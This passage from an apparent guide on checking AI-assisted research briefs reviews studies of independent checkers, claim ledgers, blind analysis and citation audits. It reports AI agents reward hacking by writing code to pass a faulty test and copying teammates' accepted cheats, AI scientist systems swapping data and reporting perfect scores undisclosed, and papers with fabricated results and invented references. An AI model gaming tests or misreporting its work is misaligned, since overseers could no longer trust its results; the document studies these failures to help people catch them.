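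Gorbett and colleagues got a less encouraging result with 15 open models that judged whether fixed statements were true. They read the verdicts from the models' internal activity with simple classifiers called probes. With one type of probe, pairing models from different families reduced the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent. With another type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, but shared errors rose slightly, from 8.4 to 8.9 per cent. Correlation accounted for only about half of the shared errors, which is why reducing it helped so little. The rest came from the formula's p₁p₂ term, which depends on how accurate the two models are. Shared errors ranged from 0.5 to 29 per cent across individual pairs, so a buyer could learn very little about a particular pair from the models' families.

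The two findings are compatible. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues, one model judged another's answer, so a judge from a different family avoided the tendency to favour reasoning like its own. In the experiment by Gorbett and colleagues, neither model had written the statements, so that advantage could not arise. A different model may help mainly because it is not biased towards the gatherer's text, and less because its knowledge differs.

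### One review from each of two models

Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, went back to the 30 texts with 150 planted errors from the earlier work on fresh sessions. Claude Opus 4.6 had written them, and now three models from OpenAI and Google reviewed them too. The main comparison held the number of reviews at two:

| Two reviews | Planted errors found |
|---|---|
| Two fresh sessions of Claude Opus 4.6 | 64 of 150 (42.7%) |
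| One fresh session of Claude Opus 4.6 and one of GPT-5.4 | 85 of 150 (56.7%) |

The difference of 14 percentage points is statistically significant (p = 0.006), but it does not show that using different models was the cause, because GPT-5.4 may simply have been the better reviewer. On its own, GPT-5.4 found 64 errors, as many as the two Claude sessions together. A fairer comparison is between the mixed pair and two reviews by GPT-5.4. On the 29 texts with complete records, the mixed pair found 82 of 145 errors and the two GPT-5.4 reviews found 76, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.18). Song therefore does not claim to have separated the effect of a different model from the effect of a more capable one.

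Claude missed 94 of the 150 errors, GPT-5.4 missed 86, and both missed the same 65. The joint miss rate was 43 per cent, against the 36 per cent expected if their misses were unrelated, which makes r about 0.31. Each model caught some errors that the other missed, but together they still missed more than two unrelated reviewers of the same ability would have.

Song used the best run of the fresh Claude sessions in this comparison, though the mix of English and Korean may again have lowered Claude's score. Across all the runs, mixed pairs found 45 to 57 per cent of the errors, and pairs of Claude sessions found 30 to 43 per cent.

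Gemini 2.5 Flash, a weak outside model and the cheapest of the three, scored no better than Claude reviewing its own work in the original conversation. Claude did best on program code, which it had written itself, but every outside model beat it on technical tutorials. A policy brief is more like a tutorial than a program, though Song did not test whether the difference between code and tutorials was statistically significant.

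Outside models also raise some false objections of their own. By Song's automatic count, about 9 per cent of the false objections came from the reviewing model's own assumptions, and most of these wrongly claimed that a feature or tool from the other developer did not exist. At the health agency, a checker might reject a genuine study because it was published after the checker's training ended. Searching for the study would show that it exists.

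### Seven ways to separate a checker from a gatherer

A checker can differ from the gatherer in several respects, and each deals with different causes of error.

| What differs | What this removes | What it leaves | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Attachment to the draft, and the writer's private knowledge of what a sentence should mean | Common training and opinions; passages that mislead everyone | A qualified person's time |
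| Session | The model's notes and half-finished reasoning; most of its bias towards text in its own turn | The model's gaps in knowledge and some leniency towards its own errors | Little money, but the checker loses useful background |
| Model | Some habits and gaps of one model | Errors that most models make | More wrong objections to sort out; possibly a weaker checker |
| Developer | Some effects of one company's data and training methods | Public data and methods that many companies share | A second contract, and a second company that handles the documents |
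| Information | The pull of the gatherer's notes, search results or conclusion | Faults in any source that both still use | A repeated search; objections that arise from missing background |
| Incentive | A reward for one particular answer | Honest mistakes | Pay that does not depend on the result |
| Reporting line | Pressure from a manager who wants a particular result | Honest mistakes and shared assumptions | An independent post, and often a slower decision |

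A model that checks its own work in a fresh session can still miss many of its errors. In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had six models answer questions about medical images, then judge wrong answers in fresh sessions that did not say which model had written them. After adjusting for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each answer was, they found that every model accepted its own wrong answers more readily than those of the other five, with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those odds, a model that accepted half of the others' errors would accept about 70 to 90 per cent of its own. These were small open models, and larger ones might do better.

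Jin and colleagues also hid the wrong answer and had the model solve the problem again. It repeated the same error, or one compatible with it, 79 per cent of the time. Withholding information cannot help much if the checker then makes the same mistake unaided. The researchers got better results by having the model look for one visible detail that would distinguish the proposed answer from an alternative. This overturned 24 per cent of the wrong answers that the models had accepted, but also 12 per cent of the right ones. A checker of the triage brief could similarly ask which group of patients a table's heading names, rather than whether the whole claim seems correct.

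What to withhold depends on the task. The checker needs the claim and the source, but rarely the gatherer's reasons for believing the claim. Song also tried hiding the original request from the outside reviewers. The two weaker models improved slightly, but the strongest did not. Song did not test whether these changes could be due to chance.

Incentives and reporting lines matter most when someone wants a particular answer. If an agency's director has already promised the minister a purchase and will keep asking for new reviews until one is favourable, changing the model will not help. However, even an independent auditor will miss an analyst's errors about confidence intervals if both misunderstand them in the same way.

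### Contact between the roles

Separation can also weaken during the work, as people and AI agents read one another's notes. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this with AI agents that solved programming problems. One test in each problem was faulty, so a correct program could not pass it. The instructions told agents to report the faulty test and forbade writing code just to produce the answer it expected, which Vaid counted as cheating.

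GPT-5.6 Luna, the model in most of the experiments, cheated 7 per cent of the time when it worked alone. Vaid then put agents in teams that shared a record of everyone's submissions and whether an automatic check had accepted them. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those that saw only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them in the record also cheated. Agents can still learn how to cheat from a rejected attempt. Warnings from an honest teammate helped if nobody had yet accepted the cheat. After a warning, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent when it was labelled as accepted.

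Starting a new session offered some protection. In the same conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on a second problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's written notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent.

Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that other researchers, using a different set-up, found an earlier Claude model more prone to copying than one of OpenAI's. All the tasks were programming problems, and the agents were producing work rather than checking it, so the results are only indirect evidence about a research brief. Still, an agent that sees "accepted" beside a claim with no page reference could plausibly stop supplying page references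 itself.

The health agency can take some easy precautions. The checker should record a verdict before reading the gatherer's notes or another checker's verdict, and the shared file should list a claim as accepted only after someone has tested it against the source. Rejected claims probably belong in a separate file that gathering agents cannot read, although Vaid suggests this only as something to test. A checker who can't tell what a sentence means should still ask the gatherer, preferably in writing and after recording the first verdict.

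### Which checker to choose

A lone researcher who has gathered evidence with one AI model should start a fresh session with a strong model from another developer and give it the draft and the sources, but not the notes. If the only alternative is much weaker, a fresh session with the original model is probably better. The researcher should then personally read the sources for the few claims the conclusion depends on, since both models may well have misread them in the same way.

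A team can add a colleague who took no part in the search, has no stake in the answer and does not already favour the triage tool. The colleague and the outside model should both check the important claims, and neither should see the other's verdicts until both have finished. Either one is enough for the remaining claims.

For a high-stakes decision, such as buying software that could overlook heart attacks, the agency needs a strong model from a different developer, a second search that starts from the question rather than the gatherer's list of studies, and a qualified person who reports to someone other than the purchase's sponsor. It should also test candidate reviewers together before relying on them. Suppose it plants 20 errors in an old brief, and an analyst misses six. One model also misses six, including five that the analyst missed. Another misses eight, including three that the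 analyst missed. The first model is the better reviewer on its own, but it and the analyst together miss five errors, while the second model and the analyst together miss three. A difference of two could be luck, so the agency should plant more errors before paying much for the second model.

If every reader has trouble with the same passage, another reviewer will add little, so the agency should ask the study's authors what they meant or get the underlying data.

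## Collecting evidence so that someone else can check it

Even a well-chosen checker cannot test a sentence like "several studies found shorter waits" without repeating the search. Whoever gathers the evidence therefore has to keep records while working, because nobody can reliably reconstruct most of them afterwards.

### Rules and a log

The gatherer first writes down the question and the rules for including a study. For example, the health agency might ask whether the triage tool shortens waits without making urgent patients wait longer, and include only studies of real patients that compare the tool with ordinary triage. If the agents choose the rules after seeing the results, they can nearly always find a plausible reason to leave out an inconvenient study.

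Researchers often depart from such plans. *Comparing dream to reality* examined early preregistered studies, which had plans filed in advance. Fourteen studies reported analyses that were not in the plan, and only three of them disclosed all of those analyses. Seven used a different statistical model from the planned one, and four of them disclosed the change. Some changes are sensible, so the agency should allow them, but the gatherer should record the date of each change, the reason for it and whether the results were already known.

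During the search, the gatherer logs every query word for word, with the date, the database and the number of results. The log also lists each source the gatherer opened and rejected, and the rule it failed. If none of the queries includes missed heart attacks, a checker can see that nobody looked for harm. A second screener can go through the rejected sources without repeating the search.

When an AI agent gathers the evidence, the software that runs its searches should write the log, because the agent's own account of a long session may contain the same mistakes as the brief.

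### The claim ledger

Next, the gatherer splits the draft into single claims. The sentence "After installing the tool in January, the hospital cut its average wait from 62 minutes to 48" contains a date and two figures, and it implies that the tool caused the drop. A checker who finds both figures in the study may mark the whole sentence as verified, so each part needs its own row in the claim ledger.

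Each row gives the source, the exact place in it and a short passage copied word for word. *AI-Assisted Literature Work*, a set of teaching materials from the University of British Columbia's School of Population and Public Health, recommends recording each number's row label, column heading, table number and page, along with a quotation from around the cell. In one of its examples, an AI tool found the right table but read 0.81 as 0.79, an equally plausible value. In another, a model reported that a study had evaluated a statistical method that the paper only mentioned. A page number alone would not have exposed that error, because the method's name appears in the paper.

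The ledger also separates what a source reports from what the gatherer infers. The claim that the tool cut waiting by 14 minutes is an inference, so instead of a source, its row lists the claims it depends on. The checker can test the subtraction and leave the challengers to examine whether the tool caused the drop. If one of the figures turns out to be wrong, the agency can see which conclusions depend on it.

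Finally, the gatherer lists what the search did not find, such as separate figures for missed heart attacks in women, and where they looked. Otherwise a reader cannot tell whether the evidence is missing or the search was poor. The UBC materials allow the label "not found" only after someone has also tried synonyms and table labels. AI tools may instead make up the missing result. When the materials' author asked 25 AI systems for a result that a paper did not contain, 19 pointed out that it wasn't there, two gave a number and then corrected it, and four supplied an answer anyway, one of them by inventing a green line in a graph.

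Here are two rows from the agency's ledger, set out as columns so that they fit on the page.

| Field | Row 31 | Row 58 |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The hospital's average wait was 62 minutes in the year before it installed the tool. | The tool gave too low a priority to 4.1 per cent of all patients. |
| Source | Study 12, published version, saved 3 March | Study 23, published version, saved 4 March |
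| Locator | Page 6, table 2, row "Mean wait, all patients", column "Year before" | Page 9, table 3, row "Priority too low", second column |
| Passage | "Mean wait, all patients (minutes): 62" | "Priority too low (%): 4.1" |
| Report or inference | Report | Report |
| Gatherer's confidence | High | High |
| State of check | Not yet checked | Not yet checked |

Row 31 is sound, but row 58 uses the wrong figure. The study exists, the page is right and the table does contain the figure 4.1, but it is in the second column, which covers only adults. The figure for all patients, two columns further along, is 6.8 per cent, because the tool did worse with children. The gatherer left the column heading out of both the locator and the passage, so a checker who reads only the ledger will probably pass the claim, while one who opens the table has a good chance of catching the error.

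### Freezing the package

The gatherer then freezes the package by storing the brief, the ledger, the log and copies of the sources as one numbered version. Without a frozen version, a challenger may attack a sentence that the gatherer has already deleted, or the director may approve wording that nobody reviewed. A program can compute a hash of the files, a short code that will almost certainly change if anyone alters a single character. The gatherer puts any correction in a new version with a list of changes, so the checker needs to recheck only the changed rows and the inferences that depend on them.

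Keeping copies of the sources matters because published material also changes. A test of AI research systems reported in 2025 that an auditor who saw only the finished papers was right 51 per cent of the time. The version published in October 2026 gives 53.7 per cent. A checker who opened a different version from the one cited would reject a correct claim.

### Why the raw material must travel with the result

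That test also gives the best reason to send more than the brief and its ledger. *The more you automate, the less you see* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2026) studied two "AI scientists", Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2. These are systems of AI agents that take a research topic, run experiments and write a paper. The researchers invented a task so that neither system could have seen it in training. Each item was a row of coloured shapes, which a hidden rule either accepted or rejected. A rule might accept a row only if it had exactly three triangles and its fourth shape was red, for example. The systems had to develop and test methods for predicting whether a row would be accepted.

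The researchers controlled the rules and the data, so they could test for four pitfalls separately. The first was choosing convenient benchmarks, the datasets on which researchers test a method. Each system had to choose four of 20 datasets. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah, 2025), the earlier version of the paper, gives the figures. Agent Laboratory picked the first four on the list in 82 per cent of the runs in which it chose any datasets. The AI Scientist v2 took 47 per cent of its choices from the easiest group when it could see the best previous scores, compared with 18 per cent when it could not.

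The second pitfall was data leakage, which occurs when a system uses the test data while developing its method. The researchers secretly reversed 20 or 30 per cent of the test answers, so a score well above 80 or 70 per cent, respectively, would be suspicious. They found no clear case of a system doing this. But The AI Scientist v2 reported a perfect score in three of its 20 runs, after replacing the supplied data with a smaller or synthetic set. Its papers did not always disclose these changes.

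The researchers tested for metric misuse, the third pitfall, by offering two equally valid ways of scoring the results and arranging the data so that one would look better. Neither system consistently chose the more favorable score, but Agent Laboratory's choice depended on which score the instructions listed first, and The AI Scientist v2 used neither in 16 of 40 runs.

The fourth was post hoc selection, which means trying several experiments and reporting the one with the best test result. The researchers gave each system five finished experiments and reversed their test scores, so that the experiment that did worst in development had the best test score. The AI Scientist v2 never chose that experiment before the reversal, but chose it 49 per cent of the time afterwards. For Agent Laboratory, the share rose from 1 to 10 per cent.

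The researchers then had a language model audit projects for each pitfall. Half the projects contained it, so guessing would be right about 50 per cent of the time. These are the results from the 2025 version:

| Pitfall | Correct with the paper alone | Correct with the paper, logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Convenient benchmarks | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Data leakage | 45.5% | 80.0% |
| Metric misuse | 49.0% | 73.5% |
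| Post hoc selection | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The 2026 version adds a fifth category, undisclosed changes to the data, and reports 53.7 per cent from the paper alone and 81.5 per cent with logs and code. The two sets of figures are not directly comparable, but in both, the auditor did little better than chance until it could see how the system had produced the paper.

The auditor had help that an ordinary checker would lack. Its instructions described the pitfall to look for, and the researchers had planted some of the flaws themselves. In the 2025 version, even with logs and code, it flagged 30 per cent of the clean projects as well as 78 per cent of the flawed ones. If 100 of 1,000 projects were flawed, it would correctly flag 78 and wrongly flag 270. Someone would still have to examine each flag, and only about 22 per cent of the flags would be correct.

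The health agency's brief could hide the same kind of selection. Suppose its agents compared waiting times in five ways and reported only the comparison that most favoured the tool. The figure would match its source, and the ledger would not show the other four comparisons. The package should therefore include the data, any code and the output of every calculation, including those the brief does not use. A checker can also use these files to find simpler errors. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites an evaluation in which Joeran Beel and colleagues found wrong or invented numbers in four of the seven papers an AI scientist produced.

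### The case for withholding the conclusion

A checker who receives all this at once also receives the gatherer's opinions. Forensic scientists have faced the same problem. In 2004, FBI examiners linked Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, to a fingerprint on a bag of detonators found after the Madrid train bombings. Spanish police later matched the print to someone else. The US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General investigated the error and found that one cause was circular reasoning, in which examiners let Mayfield's clear prints influence what they saw in the unclear one from Madrid.

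Linear sequential unmasking is a procedure meant to prevent this. The examiner studies the crime-scene print and records its features before seeing the suspect's print, and may later revise that record within limits but cannot erase it. An expanded version applies to other evidence too. *Evaluating the validity of testimony* explains that experts should start with the least biasing, most objective and most relevant information, so a handwriting expert reads the disputed document before seeing the suspect's writing. *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* (Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues, 2022) provides a worksheet for doing this in real cases. The FBI laboratory now documents the two steps separately and uses blind verification in certain cases, according to Forensic Resources' *Review of the FBI's Progress Responding to the Recommendations*.

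Experiments support the worry behind the procedure. *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (Stewart and Kukucka, 2025) describes one in which fingerprint examiners changed 17 per cent of their earlier judgments after learning that the suspect had confessed or had an alibi. In the paper's own experiment, 149 volunteers compared a criminal's photograph with three faces, each shown with a random confidence score presented as the output of software. On a seven-point similarity scale, they rated the face with the highest score 4.2 on average and the face with the lowest score 3.2.

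However, the scores did not affect which face the volunteers finally identified as the criminal's, and most volunteers did badly on an attention check. The study is therefore only modest evidence for hiding the "High" in the ledger's confidence field. It shows that extra information can sway a judgment, but not that a particular order of work reduces mistakes.

Physicists hide the answer from themselves to avoid a habit described in *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*. Experimenters who get an unexpected result look for a bug, fix what they find and stop once the result agrees with expectations, so errors that happen to produce the expected answer remain. Roodman's *Blind Analysis in Particle Physics* describes an early remedy from the 1930s. Frank Dunnington's measurement of a property of the electron depended on an angle in his apparatus, so he asked his machinist to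 choose an angle near 340 degrees and didn't measure it exactly until he was ready to publish.

KTeV, an experiment on subatomic particles called kaons, did this with software, which displayed

hidden value = s × true value + C,

where s was secretly either 1 or −1 and C was a secret random number. The physicists could see how much a correction changed the result, but not whether it moved the result towards the value they expected.

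Some evidence suggests that physicists needed this. Roodman cites a set of particle-lifetime measurements that agreed so closely that chance would produce such agreement only 1.5 per cent of the time. In *On the measurement of cosmological parameters*, Croft and Dailey (2011) examined 28 measurements of dark energy published since 2003. Only two were more than one standard error from the value Croft and Dailey took as correct, compared with about nine expected if the errors were independent and the error bars accurate. But overcautious error bars or shared data could produce the same pattern.

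A randomised comparison in psychology, *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023), gives more direct evidence of a benefit. Of 120 teams analysing the same data, 59 were blinded, meaning they developed their analysis on an altered copy of the data, and 61 preregistered a plan. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often and took about the same time. The experiment did not test whether blinding made the teams' conclusions more accurate.

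### The case against

Withholding information can also hide mistakes. In *Blind analysis in Physics experiments*, Golub (2023) argues that physicists have little evidence of bias and that blinding makes it harder to investigate faulty equipment or unexpected results. KTeV had to reveal the secret sign early to examine its sources of error properly. Golub also cites a team that focused on removing background noise and overlooked a particle decay it could have seen on the first day. That example supports blinding too, because an earlier experiment had misled the team by reporting a much lower limit for the decay.

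Some forensic scientists similarly argue that context makes their decisions more accurate. William Thompson replied with a mathematical model, described in *Science, evidence, law, and justice*. In the model, irrelevant information leads examiners to declare a match on weaker evidence, which can markedly increase the risk of convicting an innocent person. But it is not always obvious in advance which information is irrelevant. According to *Decision-making at the crime scene*, it remains unclear how investigators could apply the expanded unmasking procedure at a crime scene.

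For a research brief, the main danger is that a checker who does not know the requirements cannot see what is missing. If the director asked whether the tool is safe for children and the brief never mentions them, it fails to answer the question even if every claim matches its source. The auditor in the experiment by Luo and colleagues always had the task description, so it could compare the system's actions with the task's requirements. Song's fresh sessions did slightly worse when they had the original request, though that difference may have been due to chance. Even if the request biases checkers a little, they need it to notice omissions.

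### A staged handover

The agency can give the checker the requirements at the start and withhold only the gatherer's answers. Astronomers did something similar in *Measurement of Ω_m, Ω_Λ from a blind analysis of Type Ia supernovae*. They hid the two final values until they had settled the method, but kept as much other information as possible visible. The agency's handover then has three stages.

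| Stage | What the checker receives | What the checker records before going on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The director's question, the inclusion rules and the saved sources; for each important claim, a question in place of the gatherer's answer | An answer to each question, its exact place in the source, and how certain it is |
| 2 | The ledger without the confidence field; the search log, data, code and outputs | A verdict on every claim, and any search or result that seems to be missing |
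| 3 | The full brief, with the gatherer's notes and confidence | Requirements that the brief does not meet, conclusions that go beyond the claims, and any changed verdict with the reason |

In the first stage for row 58, the checker looks up the share of all patients who received too low a priority in Study 23, and writes down 6.8 per cent from the "All patients" column of table 3. In the second stage, the checker sees that the ledger has 4.1 per cent instead. A checker who began with 4.1 would have found that number in the table too, and might have stopped there.

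Someone other than the checker has to hold the hidden material, as Dunnington's machinist did. *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* proposes an independent "data guardian" who scrambles a dataset so that researchers can test their methods without seeing the real results. At the health agency, an administrator or a program could write the first-stage questions and release each part after the checker saves the previous answers. That person or program can also use the gatherer's confidence, without showing it to the checker, to decide which claims need the closest attention.

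The agency should decide in advance what has to happen before each release. *Dark Energy Survey Year 3 Results* (2025) revealed its results only after three measures had fallen within ranges calculated from 50 simulations. *Hyper Suprime-Cam Year 3 Results* (2023) committed to publishing whatever it found, without changing the method after seeing the answer. A checker needs more freedom, because the gatherer's notes may reveal a misunderstanding. The checker can change a verdict at the third stage, but the original verdict stays on file. If nearly all the changes favour the gatherer, the adjudicator should ask why.

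Luo and colleagues gave their auditor the whole record at once, so their results do not show whether this order would work better. Answering questions before seeing the claims also takes longer. With a human checker, the agency might use the first stage only for the ten or so claims the recommendation depends on, and start the rest at the second stage. An AI checker could probably answer questions about all 100 claims with little extra time or expense.

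## Checking each claim against its source

The checker now has the package and must find out which of the brief's 100 claims match their sources. In the invented example, ten are wrong. Recent audits of real AI-assisted work suggest that this error rate is not unusual and would be low for some systems.

### How often claims fail

*FABSCORE* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 144 papers written mostly or entirely by AI, together with their code. A coding agent (an AI agent that can read and run programs) listed 6,978 claims, consisting of numerical results and figure labels. It checked the code and logs for anything that contradicted them, and ran experiments where reading was not enough. It confirmed 50.0 per cent of the claims and found that 21.2 per cent contradicted the code, the data or the recorded results. It could not settle the other 28.8 per cent because the code was missing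 or there was too little evidence.

The researchers call these contradictions fabrications, though they use the word for programming bugs as well as invented values. Most often, the paper described an experiment that the code did not carry out. In one case, the paper reported a measured success rate of 85.5 per cent, but the program had only added random noise to a fixed value of 0.85.

Human experts confirmed 142 of the 144 fabrications the agent reported in a sample of 30 papers, a precision of 98.6 per cent. Nobody searched for fabrications it had missed, so its recall is unknown. The fabrication rate ranged from 0.4 per cent of claims for the newest research system to 53.6 per cent for the worst, so the average describes this collection of papers better than it describes AI research in general.

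Invented references are much rarer in published work, but the rate is rising fast. Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues audited 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and published the results in *The Lancet* in May 2026. According to CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026), they found 4,046 references to papers that do not exist, or about one in 24,000. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 had at least one such reference. By 2025 it was one in 458, and during the first seven weeks of 2026 it was one in 277.

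The audit cannot show how many of these came from language models, because paper mills (businesses that sell fraudulent manuscripts) invent references too. Practical Neurology notes that the audit left out references without an identifier from PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and estimated precision but not recall, so it may have missed many invented references.

A more common fault is a real source that does not support the claim. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models that searched the web and wrote cited reports. For the models from the leading companies, at least 94 per cent of the links worked and at least 80 per cent led to a relevant page, but the page supported the stated facts only 39 to 77 per cent of the time. When the researchers raised the limit on searches and other tool calls from 2 to 150, the rate of support fell from 79 to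 17 per cent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. They used another model to make these judgements and counted uncertain cases as unsupported.

Newer models still overstate their sources. In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) also used a model to score the main conclusions of reports from seven systems, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. On every set of questions, at least 22 per cent of each system's conclusions were materially stronger or broader than the cited documents justified. For Gemini Deep Research, the share was 85 to 93 per cent.

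Human reviewers judged the reports in *DealsFlow* (2026) more favourably. An AI system wrote these reports about possible investments. Two people rated 240 cited claims and found 84.2 per cent fully supported, but 14 of the 20 reports needed at least one correction, most often to tone down or qualify a claim.

People make the same mistakes without AI. *How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of studies of medical journals, which estimated that 25.4 per cent of citations misreported their source, about half of them seriously. A checker should expect to find errors in a careful colleague's work too.

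### Five checks, from cheap to costly

The checker can save time by starting with the quickest test. A program can look up every reference in the brief within minutes, whereas a specialist may need an hour to judge whether a study is sound. If a claim fails an early test, the gatherer has to fix it before anyone spends time on the later ones.

| Question | What a program can do | What a model can do | What a person should do |
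|---|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | Look up the title, authors and identifier in several databases | Separate likely inventions from misspelt or shortened titles | Confirm each suspected invention |
| Does the passage occur in it? | Search the saved copy for the exact words | Find the passage if the layout defeats the search | Read graphs and poor scans |
| Do numbers, units and signs match? | Compare digits, convert units and repeat sums | Read the row and column headings | Settle ambiguous labels |
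| Does the passage support the claim as worded? | Very little | Give a first verdict and point to the doubtful words | Decide about overstated and partly supported claims |
| Is the source sound and current? | Look for retractions and newer versions | List weaknesses in the method | Decide how much the source can prove |

**Does the source exist?** Reading a reference closely will not expose a good fake. The fake references in the *Lancet* audit were correctly formatted, fitted the citing paper's topic and named real researchers. Topaz and colleagues used a program to retrieve the record for each identifier and compare it with the reference. If the two did not match, the program searched four databases for the title to distinguish papers that do not exist from real papers with the wrong identifier. They also used AI to recognise harmless differences such as abbreviated titles, according to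 Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026).

A person still has to check what the program flags. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of papers on computing education, examined 464 suspicious references by hand and could confirm only 30 as fabricated. A gatherer who deleted every flagged reference would probably lose many real sources. The checker also cannot assume that someone else has already done this work. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) estimates that 78.8 per cent of nonexistent references get past the moderators of the preprint server arXiv.

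This test finds the two invented studies in the agency's brief, but a real paper can pass it and still contradict the claim it is cited for. *MagTrace* (2026) tested AI systems on questions about the magnetic properties of materials. When a model cited real papers from memory, 17 per cent of the abstracts that the researchers could check contradicted the claim. With a search tool, the share was still 5 to 7 per cent.

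**Does the passage occur in it?** A program can search the saved source for the words in the claim ledger, ignoring differences in capitalisation or spacing. This catches invented quotations but does not test whether a quotation supports the claim. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, had fourteen models answer 222 clinical questions from medical guidelines and attach a word-for-word quotation to every claim. Claude Opus 5 supplied a genuine quotation for 98.0 per cent of its claims, but the quotations fully supported only 37.1 per cent. For the best models, the quotations fully supported 72 to 78 per cent.

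Most of the unsupported claims were not false; the model had often quoted too little. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotations, the share of Claude's claims with full support rose to 85.1 per cent. Support may also be in a different document. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found that a substantial share of claims in AI answers were supported by another source cited elsewhere in the same answer. A checker therefore needs a verdict between "right" and "wrong", such as "return for a better passage", or the agency will discard true claims.

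**Do numbers, units and signs match?** A program can compare the figures, recognise that 0.65 and 65 per cent are the same, and confirm that 62 minus 48 is 14. Row 58 of the agency's ledger, which gives the adult figure of 4.1 as the figure for all patients, would pass these checks because 4.1 does appear in the table. A program can also reject any row that has no column heading, but someone then has to open the table and read it.

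A model can do that reading, but it may silently correct an error instead of reporting it. Liu and colleagues found this in the written reasoning of models checking citations, which tended to fix a wrong name or a garbled term before judging the sentence. This is another reason to ask the checker for the value before showing it the claim, as in the staged handover. The checker should then find most of the four wrong figures in the brief.

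**Does the passage support the claim as worded?** Programs are nearly useless for this check, and even well-meaning authors make mistakes here. One research team reviewed 220 papers to see how many focus groups each study had used. The team later examined 205 articles that cited the review and found that about half had treated its description as a recommendation for how many to use.

Liu and colleagues, who report that example, tested eight models on 1,453 citations, each shown with the relevant passage from the source. When the models could reason first, they separated correct citations from incorrect ones with an average F1 of about 95 per cent. They did much worse at naming the error, with an average F1 of 54 per cent over ten categories, and no model did better than 53 per cent on claims broader than their evidence. The first result probably overstates their ability, because the researchers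 had written most of the errors on purpose, and in nearly a third of the items the passage gave the claim no support at all, which the models found easy to spot. The agency's four overstated claims are harder, because the study does cover waiting times.

A checker can narrow the question by asking which words in the claim go beyond the passage. In "the tool reduces waiting times", that word is "reduces", because the study's wording is "may reduce". It also helps to read past the quoted sentence, because the limits on a finding are often a page away. Singha Roy and colleagues had one AI agent search all the cited documents for support for each conclusion and another search for anything that limited or contradicted it.

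A checker should take particular care over sentences that merge several studies. Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, traced errors through research systems in which several agents pass notes to one another. In Nvidia's AI-Q, 3.8 per cent of the extracts from single documents had a fault, compared with 62.0 per cent of the sentences in summaries that combined everything a search had returned. The agent that assembled the report introduced 84.7 per cent of the errors in the final reports. About a third of that agent's errors were statements that its notes did not support, and the rest were missing or incomplete citations. The checker should therefore compare the brief's final wording with the study itself, never with an agent's notes on it.

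A program can check whether a source has been retracted or has a later version, but the lack of a retraction notice is weak evidence that the source is sound. The University of Eastern Finland reported in its announcement of the *Lancet* audit that, when the audit was done, publishers had taken no action on 98.4 per cent of the papers with invented references. Some of those references had already reached systematic reviews, so an important figure from a review article is worth tracing back to the study that measured it.

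The rest requires someone who knows the field. A 2021 trial of the triage tool may report its results accurately but provide little evidence about the version now on sale if the company has since replaced the model inside it.

### Where a program can settle the matter

If a mathematical proof is written in a formal language such as Lean, a program called a proof assistant can check every step against the rules of logic, without relying on anyone's judgement of the argument. An AI system can write the proof, and its tone has no effect on the check. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI-made discoveries are easiest to trust when a checker of this kind, rather than the model that produced them, determines which ones count. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means the same as the theorem in the paper.

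Nothing comparable exists for a policy brief. The closest alternative is to rerun the calculations, which requires the raw material. Of 24 research systems in the survey by Ding and colleagues, 83 per cent had public code, but only 38 per cent had released the execution records or the random seeds (the starting numbers that make a run repeatable). The sample is small, so these rates are only a rough guide, but they are consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that 28.8 per cent of claims could not be settled either way.

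### Programs and model auditors compared

In *VeriLoop*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) used 16 frozen workspaces to test what the low-effort checks could catch on their own. Each workspace was a folder with an AI agent's code, run logs and report. Nine were clean and seven were defective. Two of the defects had arisen naturally, and the researchers had planted the other five in copies of clean workspaces.

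The mechanical checks compared decimals in the report with those in the logs and searched the code for suspicious patterns, such as a result typed in as a constant. Three AI auditors then read the same files three times each. The table counts each auditor's majority verdict from those three readings.

| Reviewer | Defective workspaces blocked (of 7) | Clean workspaces blocked (of 9) |
|---|---|---|
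| Mechanical checks | 5 | 2 |
| Codex | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Haiku | 7 | 0 |
| Claude Sonnet | 6 | 0 |
| Mechanical checks and Codex, blocking if either objects | 7 | 2 |

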